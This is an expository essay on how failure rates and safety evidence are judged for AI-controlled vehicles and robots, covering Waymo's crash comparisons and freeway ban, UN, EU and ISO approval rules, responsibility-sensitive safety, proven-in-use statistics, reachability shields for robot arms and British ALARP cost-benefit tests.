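Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for how much it drives in each part of a city. The counts in the table below follow from the rates and reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, with the human rate treated as known.

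| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row has the largest reduction and the widest interval, because it is based on three crashes. One more crash would have lowered the reduction to 93%.

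Deaths are still too rare to judge on their own, as Waymo acknowledges. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three over that distance. The RAND benchmark counts every death, whoever was at fault, so the fleet's record includes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another. With one death in the record, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 435 million, and with two it rises to 578 million. The fleet added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027.

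Some kinds of crash are also too rare for a reliable comparison. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected from human drivers, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearest gains are at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than expected, compared with 48% fewer for rear-end injury crashes.

The comparison is Waymo's own work, but the company publishes the underlying data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The most recent of these papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles.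 It found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models with modern driver assistance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the federal regulator. It doesn't use mileage figures, so it can't establish a crash rate, but its results are consistent with Waymo's.

An official should still check the operational domain these numbers cover. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little to compare, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also pools many versions of the software, so it doesn't establish the failure rate of the version now on the road. Within those limits, the evidence is better than any simulation could provide, because it comes from real trips with passengers and doesn't depend on a simulator's accuracy. But the developer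 had to put the cars on the road before it could collect this evidence.

### What an authority asks for before approval

Europe and Japan require an authority to approve an automated driving system before anyone sells it. UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. For one common danger, another car cutting in, the original version replaces statistics with a formula. The system has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, as the other car enters the lane, is greater than

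v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a delay before the brakes take effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the threshold is 1.18 seconds, so the system must avoid hitting any car that cuts in more than about 12 metres ahead. The regulation allows for the possibility that a crash may be unavoidable if the gap is smaller.

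Germany's motor transport authority approved the first such system in Europe, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021. It could do so without a measured fatality rate because the domain was so narrow. The car drove itself only on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h, a person sat ready to take over, and the regulation specified what the car had to do in the main dangerous situations. The authority also audited how the company had developed and tested the system. A robotaxi in a city faces more kinds of dangerous situations than a short list can cover, and it has nobody in the driver's seat.

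For vehicles without a driver, EU type approval comes closest to setting a numerical target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. As an indication, it suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for comparable transport, and lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. Demonstrating that rate directly at 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's entire record is about 11 million hours at that speed. A new manufacturer would therefore have to rely mostly on simulation, track tests and analysis, and the approving authority would have to judge whether that evidence was credible.

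The newest UN rules move further from fixed tests. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two texts on automated driving systems, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also notes that the rules set no single performance threshold.

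Under these rules the system must pose no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. A proposed amendment to the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers show this by comparing crash data with those of a population of drivers, comparing behaviour in particular situations, or combining the two, with no approach presumed better. A coverage statement could therefore count as evidence if the manufacturer explains how it relates to the human standard.

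Britain has put nearly the same standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. This standard is stricter than the average used by RAND and Waymo, because that average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that attribute a role to alcohol in 41% of fatal crashes. If careful drivers had half the average fatality rate, the zero-failure test would need 550 million miles.

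Nobody can properly measure a careful driver's crash rate, so a manufacturer cannot compare its own rate with that benchmark, however precise its own estimate is. Waymo has modelled how an attentive, unimpaired driver would respond in particular conflicts, but it says a crash rate for such drivers is hard to produce because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### American permits and the closed freeway lanes

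American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which don't include a test of how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead collects crash reports, investigates apparent defects and oversees recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) greatly enlarged the area open to Waymo in November 2025, then banned the company from every freeway in the state a year later.

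Well before the ban, on 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. In June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software might enter a closed zone and keep driving. Despite the recall and the accompanying restrictions, Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic.

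None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or injury. The DMV still found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering places where people were working after Waymo had supposedly corrected the fault. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the ban took effect on 11 November and will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, which is the remedy for now, and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

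The decision is consistent with Waymo's excellent crash record. The company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so its 95% reduction in serious crashes provides no evidence about freeway construction zones. The failure is also systematic. Every car runs much the same software, and three of them entered a single closure on Highway 101, so those incidents are closer to one failure than to three independent ones. A crash rate averaged over all driving could stay low for years while workers in closed lanes faced a serious risk. The DMV acted when cars entered closed lanes, before there were enough injuries to measure that risk.

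A recall can also fail to fix the fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the new software had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo installed it. A developer who offers fleet mileage as evidence should therefore separate the miles driven before each major correction from those driven after it, even though this leaves fewer miles for each version.

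### Rules instead of statistics

Some engineers think the mileage calculations show that statistics are the wrong tool. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They estimated that validating a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers would take 30 billion miles of driving, and that the developer would have to start again after every software change. RSS instead defines in mathematical terms what a careful driver must do. A car that always obeys the rules never causes a crash, and if every road user obeyed them there would be no crashes.

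The simplest rule gives the minimum gap to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at no more than b. If d is negative, the required gap is zero.

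At 30 m/s (67 miles an hour), with a response time of one second, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 111 metres. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², the gap falls to 43 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² on a slippery road, the gap rises to 248 metres, assuming the front car still has good grip.

Critics have focused on these assumptions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how the formula would work on real roads, where slopes, curves, tyres and patches of ice change how hard each car can brake. A car that allowed for every combination would leave gaps so large that other drivers would keep filling them. It could keep up with traffic by assuming ordinary braking, but the guarantee would then lapse whenever conditions were worse than assumed. Choosing the parameters for RSS therefore means deciding how unlikely a braking rate must be before the car may ignore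 it, which is a judgment about probability of the kind RSS was meant to avoid.

Perception also requires a probabilistic argument, because a car can't keep its distance from something it hasn't detected. The Mobileye proposal handles sensing errors statistically and reduces the testing needed by combining separate sensing systems whose errors are roughly independent. If a dangerous error requires two out of three systems to fail in the same hour, and the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, each system may fail about once in 55,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about 164,000 hours of testing per system, instead of three billion for the whole. As with redundant software, this reduction disappears if the systems fail together, for instance in heavy rain.

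RSS also covers only the situations for which someone has written a rule. Keeping a safe distance from other vehicles would not have kept the Waymo cars out of empty closed lanes. The rules are still a useful check on a learned controller because they detect a dangerous manoeuvre regardless of how the network produced it. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 builds on this idea by listing the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must state, but it leaves most of the values to the developer.

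RSS is probably the closest thing to formal reachability in production cars. Its gap formula is a worst-case calculation of where two cars can go, simple enough to solve by hand, and Mobileye uses the model in its commercial driving systems. In 2020 Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff went further with a method that computes, while the car is moving, every position that other road users could legally reach. The car carries out a planned manoeuvre only if it avoids all of those positions and leaves a safe way to stop. They tested the method on recorded city traffic.

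Probabilistic reachability is not yet at the same stage. No manufacturer appears to have published a coverage statement about the reachable set of a production car, and Waymo's public evidence consists of crash rates. A developer who brought such a statement to a European authority would have to justify it within a safety case, with no earlier approval to cite. In the United States, no federal official would assess it before the car went on sale.

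## Robots and machinery, dangerous-failure rates and proven-in-use claims

Machinery standards set a permitted failure rate for each safety function, so a probabilistic claim seems easy to use under them. Suppose a factory robot arm moves parts between two tables, and a camera with a neural network has to stop the arm whenever a person comes within reach. In tests, the network misses one person in 1,000. The developer wants to know which grade of safety function that figure supports.

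### What the hourly rate measures

The standards use PFH, the probability of dangerous failure per hour. Strictly speaking it is an average frequency, as DGUV's *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, points out. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, and IEC 62061 grades them by safety integrity level. The bands line up:

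| Performance level | PFH | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Engineers calculate PFH from hardware data. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) gives formulas for systems with one or two channels. Their inputs include the mean time to a dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, the share that would disable both channels at once, and the planned years of service.

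A single channel with no self-tests and a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years has a PFH of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which just misses level d. Adding a second channel greatly reduces the PFH. If one dangerous fault in 50 affects both channels, these shared faults contribute only 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Self-tests and redundancy don't help when a network overlooks a person. The self-test finds no fault because the camera and processor work correctly, and a second copy of the network given the same image overlooks the same person. A performance level also requires measures against systematic failures, which the German insurers' research institute covers in its manual on the standard (IFA, 2017), but the PFH calculation doesn't include them.

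### One missed person in a thousand

The developer can still work out how often the arm will fail to stop for someone. This requires the demand rate, which is how often people come within reach:

misses per hour = entries per hour × probability of missing an entry

| How often someone enters | Misses per hour | Where this would fall in the PFH bands |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times an hour | 10⁻² | Worse than level a |
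| Once in an eight-hour shift | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | Worse than level a |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | Between c and d |
| Once a year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | Level d |

With ten entries an hour, the network exceeds the limit for level d by a factor of 10,000. To meet the limit, the network could miss at most one entry in ten million. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take 30 million entries without a miss.

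The calculation assumes that the miss rate applies to a whole entry rather than a single picture, and that people in the factory dress and move like those in the test. It also counts every miss as dangerous, which is pessimistic because the arm may be at the other table. As in the corridor, the average miss rate could hide a group the network always misses, such as people who crouch to repair the gripper.

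A developer could improve the figure by putting up a fence, without improving the network. If someone entered only once every two years, the result would fall in the band for level e. However, ISO (2023) excludes functions with such low demand from ISO 13849-1. IEC 61508 instead grades them by failures per demand, and the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is one failure in 1,000 demands.

The converted figure can be useful in a safety case if the developer states these assumptions. Entering it as a PFH would be a mistake, because the standard formulas would then reduce it to account for duplication and self-tests.

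### Proven in use

IEC 61508 has another route for components that nobody developed according to the standard. The developer can argue that a component is proven in use, meaning that its service record shows it to be safe enough. ISO 26262 has a similar route for cars. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that both calculate the required hours of service from the same formula:

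T = χ² / (2λ)

Here λ is the failure rate to be demonstrated, and χ² is a value from the chi-squared distribution with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom, where f is the number of failures in the record. With no failures, the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, IEC 61508 requires 30 million hours at 95% confidence or 46 million at 99%. A single failure raises the 95% figure to 47 million.

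ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, so 12 million hours without a failure are enough to claim the same rate. A component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of running that long without a failure, compared with 5% for 30 million hours.

The number of operating hours needed also depends on which end of the SIL band the developer has to demonstrate. Analog Devices takes SIL 2 to require 10⁻⁷ per hour, the stricter end. It suggests this may be because a component should use only a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the whole function. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists 3 million hours for 10⁻⁶ per hour, the less strict end. An assessor should agree on the target rate with the developer before anyone counts hours.

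In addition to a large total, Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, asks for comparable operating environments, complete control of design changes, and failure logs that cover both dangerous and harmless failures. It suggests at least 100 installed units.

Ladkin and Littlewood have heard from assessors that many developers just want to "put in the numbers", such as a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. They object that the sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown almost never repeats, so the record covers a tiny part of what the system might receive. In their view, the record would count as evidence only if exactly those inputs occurred again. I think this asks too much, since it would rule out almost any sampling claim, including the one about the corridor. The formula needs past and future inputs to come from the same distribution,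 but the inputs don't have to repeat.

The practical examples are more convincing. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A rare combination of inputs could trigger that mode at a new site even if it never occurred at the old ones, so a spotless record at the old sites doesn't rule out this failure. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

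Ladkin and Littlewood also require the record to include every failure. This is especially difficult for the robot's camera, because a person the network misses usually walks away unhurt and nobody notices. If workers report only one miss in ten, 30 million hours without a report support a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour instead of 10⁻⁷. A second sensor that independently recorded entries would expose the unreported misses, except those it also missed.

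### Why retraining resets the count

A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, accumulates 30 million hours in five years. If the developer leaves the network unchanged and a complete record shows no failures, those hours are enough to support a claim of at most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour at 95% confidence.

If the developer retrains the network every three months, each version runs for only 1.5 million hours. A clean record for the latest version then supports a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 20 times weaker and no better than SIL 1.

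Combining the operating hours of all versions could hide a bad one. If the first 19 versions never fail and the twentieth fails on average once in a million hours, ten times the limit, the twentieth has a 22% chance of running for its three months without a failure. In that case, the combined record would show 30 million hours without a failure, even though the network now on the robots exceeds the limit.

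Earlier service can still support confidence in the camera, the wiring and the development team, but a developer who wants to count those hours as evidence for the new version has to show separately that it is no worse than the old one.

### The rules in late 2026

ISO replaced both parts of ISO 10218, its industrial robot standard, in 2025, as the trade publication The Robot Report reported in *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new version incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people and states its functional safety requirements more explicitly.

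The main document on AI in safety functions is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full as an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives AI a usage level and a class that reflects how well engineers can assure it. The robot's detector has usage level A1 because it makes automatic decisions inside a safety function. Engineers can develop class I technology entirely under existing standards, while class II needs extra methods and class III has no known adequate methods. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III.

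The report allows a coverage statement. It says that testing gives no hard upper limit on a network's error rate, but that developers can calculate a confidence interval if the test data are similar enough to the data in service. It also recommends including more examples of rare, high-impact events than would occur naturally. Developers then have to reweight those examples to their real frequencies before quoting a failure rate, as in importance sampling.

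Formal requirements are supposed to follow in ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's German project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. Part 3, listed as *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

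The third edition of IEC 61508 would cover class II software only in combination with TS 22440, according to the draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, published by BSI, Britain's standards body. That provision does not mention class III software. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) had not yet published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC, the new edition will include a revised annex on proven-in-use arguments.

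The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive, and its corrected text sets 20 January 2027 as the main application date. According to the European Parliament, a third party must assess six categories of machinery. Two of these cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, whether in separate safety components or built into a machine.

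The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in service or also networks that stopped learning before sale. Most industrial networks, including the robot's detector, are the second kind. If the term covers them, an outside body has to assess the detector; otherwise, the manufacturer may be able to assess it itself. The network's failure rate doesn't affect which of these applies, so a developer should ask an assessment body about the definition before collecting evidence.

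The Regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. This is close to a reachability requirement, and it specifies no permitted rate of exceptions.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate for an AI product may not cover the AI's performance. In August 2026, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in cars. The certificate covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. It is useful evidence about how the centre works, but it doesn't include a miss rate for any detector.

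Hardware certificates can mislead in a similar way. BSI's draft scope for IEC 61508 allows a SIL for hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including class III. A factory could therefore buy a SIL 2 computer, install the network that misses one person in 1,000, and truthfully say that the detector runs on SIL 2 hardware.

To find out whether a learned component carries safety credit, an assessor can suppose that the network always reports an empty room. If a laser scanner still stops the arm in time, and the scanner alone meets the required level, the network has no safety credit. The network might still slow the arm early so that the scanner intervenes less often, which would improve productivity and perhaps safety. TR 5469 gives this kind of use a lower usage level, C, because the AI isn't part of the safety function but affects how often that function has to act. If the arm would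 instead hit someone, the network carries safety credit and needs its own evidence.

### Proving each movement safe

Worst-case proofs are already practical for some robot arms. Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich calculates reachable sets while the arm is moving, much as it does for cars in traffic. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses these sets in a safety check for arms controlled by neural networks. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer SARA shield, which also allows harmless contact.

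Before each small movement, the shield adds a braking manoeuvre that would bring the arm to a stop. It then calculates all the space the arm could occupy during both, and all the space each part of a person's body could reach in that time. The plan passes if these spaces don't overlap, or if the arm would be moving slowly enough to keep any collision below the injury threshold. If the plan passes, the arm makes the movement; otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. Because the arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, the guarantee holds from one cycle to the next, whatever movement the network outputs.

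The permitted energy depends on whether the arm could trap someone. A sharp edge may hit a hand with 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move, but with only 0.02 joules if it would clamp the hand against a table. The shield therefore checks whether the arm is moving towards a surface and whether the gap is narrow enough to trap a body part. When it can rule out clamping, the arm can move faster.

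Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks each beside a stationary arm, then simulated how the arm would have moved under different safety methods. They compared each result with an arm that had no safety system:

| Method | Share of the unprotected arm's movement | Provably safe under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
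| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The guarantee reduced the arm's progress by about 7% with a blunt tool, and by nearly the same amount with sharp ones. The fixed speed limit made the arm much slower and still wasn't provably safe, because a sharp tool can injure someone at 0.25 m/s. In a live test with a person working beside the moving arm, the shield achieved 93.7% and stopping at the last moment achieved 55.9%.

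To test the force limits, Thumm and colleagues made 100 clamping measurements with four tool shapes and the limits for five body parts, and none exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand for these measurements, so the results support the calculation of contact forces but don't show whether the system can find a person.

The proof also depends on assumptions about people, several of which are statistical judgements. One is that no body part approaches the arm faster than 1.6 m/s. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and someone lunges at 2.4 m/s, that person gets 24 centimetres further than the calculation allows. The shield uses body dimensions that 95% of people don't exceed, and relies on somebody to tell it when a particularly large person is working nearby. Some injury thresholds come from tests on animal tissue.

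The largest gap is perception. The shield needs people's positions to within a bounded error, and the experiments got these from a laboratory motion-tracking system. If a factory used the camera network instead, the proof would not cover the one entry in 1,000 that the network misses. At ten entries an hour, the arm would move without accounting for a person about once every 100 hours. Thumm and colleagues say that laser scanners could also supply the positions. With a conventional safety scanner of a suitable performance level, a neural network could control the arm without any network being relied on to detect people.

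### Robots that cannot simply stop

In the proof, a stopped arm counts as safe, but a humanoid robot can fall on someone if it stops balancing. Most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, according to a report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025).

ISO's standard for industrial robots that balance actively, including legged ones, is still a committee draft, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists a European version linked to the Machinery Regulation in *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026).

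A method like the SARA shield adds a safe manoeuvre to each movement, so it can't be used on a humanoid until the robot has a fallback that ends in a stable position. Like a humanoid, the aircraft in the corridor can't simply stop, so its developer would have to prove that the fallback climb stays clear of the ground.

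## Deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable

A controller that passes all its tests can still eventually kill someone, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The aviation and machinery standards mostly settle this in advance by setting a permitted failure rate for each severity or performance level. British health and safety law leaves more to judgement. It requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth, a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

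The test comes from a coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), brought after a miner died when an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to keep such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it. The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), guidance from Britain's pipeline operators, quotes another part of the judgment, which gives cost less weight as the risk grows.

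The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 now places a similar duty on employers throughout Great Britain. As in the mine, the employer has to justify leaving out a safeguard, and the official doesn't have to prove it is worth buying.

### Three regions of risk

After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out how much risk people should have to tolerate. It published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and revised it in 1992. Tolerating a risk, in HSE's sense, means living with it for the sake of some benefit while continuing to look for ways to reduce it. The limits are yearly risks of death for one person:

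| Yearly risk | What it marks | HSE's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a worker should normally bear | About the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepts |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The top of the "broadly acceptable" region | The risk of electrocution at home |

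A risk above the relevant upper limit is unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances. People may tolerate a risk between the limits if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The regulator normally doesn't press for further reductions when the risk is below one in a million. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended this framework beyond nuclear power. HSE is moving the document to web pages and does not intend to change the principles (HSE, 2025).

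The legal duty applies regardless of the limits. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, applies the duty to every risk, whatever its size. An operator who ignores a cheap precaution may therefore break the law even if the risk is below one in a million. A risk can also be unacceptable even after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

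Aircraft certifiers don't use these limits, and comparing the corridor claim with them requires converting it to a yearly risk per person. The claim allows one exit in a thousand approaches. If one exit in a hundred kills everyone aboard, a passenger who takes ten flights a year faces a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 10,000, which equals the public limit. Someone who commutes on 200 flights a year faces up to 1 in 500, twice the limit for workers.

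### Pricing an added monitor

Suppose 500 people work beside machines that a neural network controls, and each has a 2 in 100,000 chance of being killed by them in a year. A monitor would halve that risk and last ten years, so it would avert

500 workers × 10 years × 1/100,000 = 0.05 deaths

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. The monitor's benefit is therefore £113,200. HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective 1.5% a year. Discounting would reduce the monitor's benefit by about 7%, but the calculation below leaves it out.

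UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives the condition under which an operator may reject a safeguard:

costs / benefits > disproportion factor

The courts have not fixed this factor. HSE and ONR both cite evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. With a factor of 3, the operator in the example should be willing to spend up to £339,600. If the monitor costs £1 million, that is 8.8 times its benefit, so the calculation supports leaving it out.

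But the 2 in 100,000 was only a best estimate. If the upper confidence bound on the risk is ten times higher, the answer changes:

| | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each worker | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Deaths averted over ten years | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Value of averting them | £113,200 | £1,132,000 |
| Highest justified cost, with a factor of 3 | £339,600 | £3,396,000 |
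| £1 million monitor | Not required | Required |

At the upper bound, the monitor costs less than its benefit, so the operator would have to install it even without a disproportion factor. Both risks lie in the middle region for workers. If the 500 people were members of the public, the upper bound would also put the risk above the limit of 1 in 10,000.

A tenfold gap between the upper bound and the observed failure rate is not unusual. It occurs at 99.95% confidence when a long test ends with a single failure. The gap is harder to handle when there are no failures. The corridor network's 13,809 failure-free approaches give an observed rate of zero, at which no safeguard would be worth its cost, while the bound is one in a thousand. If we make the odd assumption that every failure rate was equally likely before the test, the average failure rate after it is about 1 in 13,800, 14 times lower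 than the bound.

HSE expects operators to vary the uncertain inputs, especially when they use the calculation to argue that no further safeguard is needed. Here the conclusion changes across the range of values consistent with the evidence, so the calculation can't justify leaving the monitor out. The operator can install it or pay for more testing. With a factor of 3, the upper bound would have to fall below about 6 in 100,000 before the £1 million monitor became too expensive.

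The upper bound isn't right for every decision. If an operator has one budget for two hazards, comparing upper bounds will favour spending on the hazard with less test data, even if the other kills more people. ONR wants both best-estimate and more cautious analysis for complex, high-hazard plants, partly to give a realistic picture of the risk.

The value placed on a life can also decide the case. The London Economic reported an academic proposal to raise the government's figure from about £1.8 million to £8.59 million. At that value and with a factor of 3, the best estimate alone would require the operator to spend up to £1.29 million, which is enough to buy the monitor.

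### Tests that compare a new system with an old one

French railways and metros require a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The new system can be worse for one hazard if lower risk from other hazards makes up for it. Suppose the older machines in the example killed 5 in 100,000 workers a year. The new machines would then pass without the monitor if judged by the best estimate of their risk, but would fail even with the monitor if judged by the upper bound.

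Minimum endogenous mortality, a German criterion described in the European railway standard EN 50126, sets a fixed limit on risk. It starts from the lowest background death rate of any age group, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year for children aged 5 to 15. On the assumption that a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems, each system may add a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The best estimate puts the machines in the example at twice this limit, and the monitor would bring them down to exactly the limit. The operator would therefore have to install the monitor or find another way to halve the risk, whatever the cost.

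For automated driving, Germany's ethics commission proposed a "positive balance of risks" test in 2017, under which a licence is justified only if the system is expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes would easily pass on the roads it covers. But a system can pass this test and still seriously endanger a small group, such as the workers in closed freeway lanes.

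The comparative tests are easier to apply than ALARP when the old system has a good accident record, because nobody has to put a price on a life. They are less useful for a system with no obvious predecessor, such as a pilotless landing approach guided by camera. They also let the developer stop improving safety too early. ALARP would require a £100 monitor that halved the remaining deaths, but the French rule wouldn't once the new machines matched the old ones.

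### Objections to ALARP

A small average risk can hide a large risk to a few people. In the example, the expected deaths among the 500 workers total 0.01 a year. If the entire risk falls on the five who clear jams from the machines, each faces a 1 in 500 chance of death a year, twice the limit for workers. The monitor would still avert 0.05 deaths, so the cost-benefit calculation would not change.

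HSE illustrates the problem with hang-gliding, where the risk averaged over the whole country doesn't measure the danger to people who hang-glide. It also declined to adopt a proposed limit on the average risk to workers at a plant, because the average depends on which workers the operator counts. The remedy is to calculate the risk for the most exposed people and compare that with the limit. A coverage statement averaged over all shifts doesn't give this figure, so the developer needs separate evidence for the people who clear jams.

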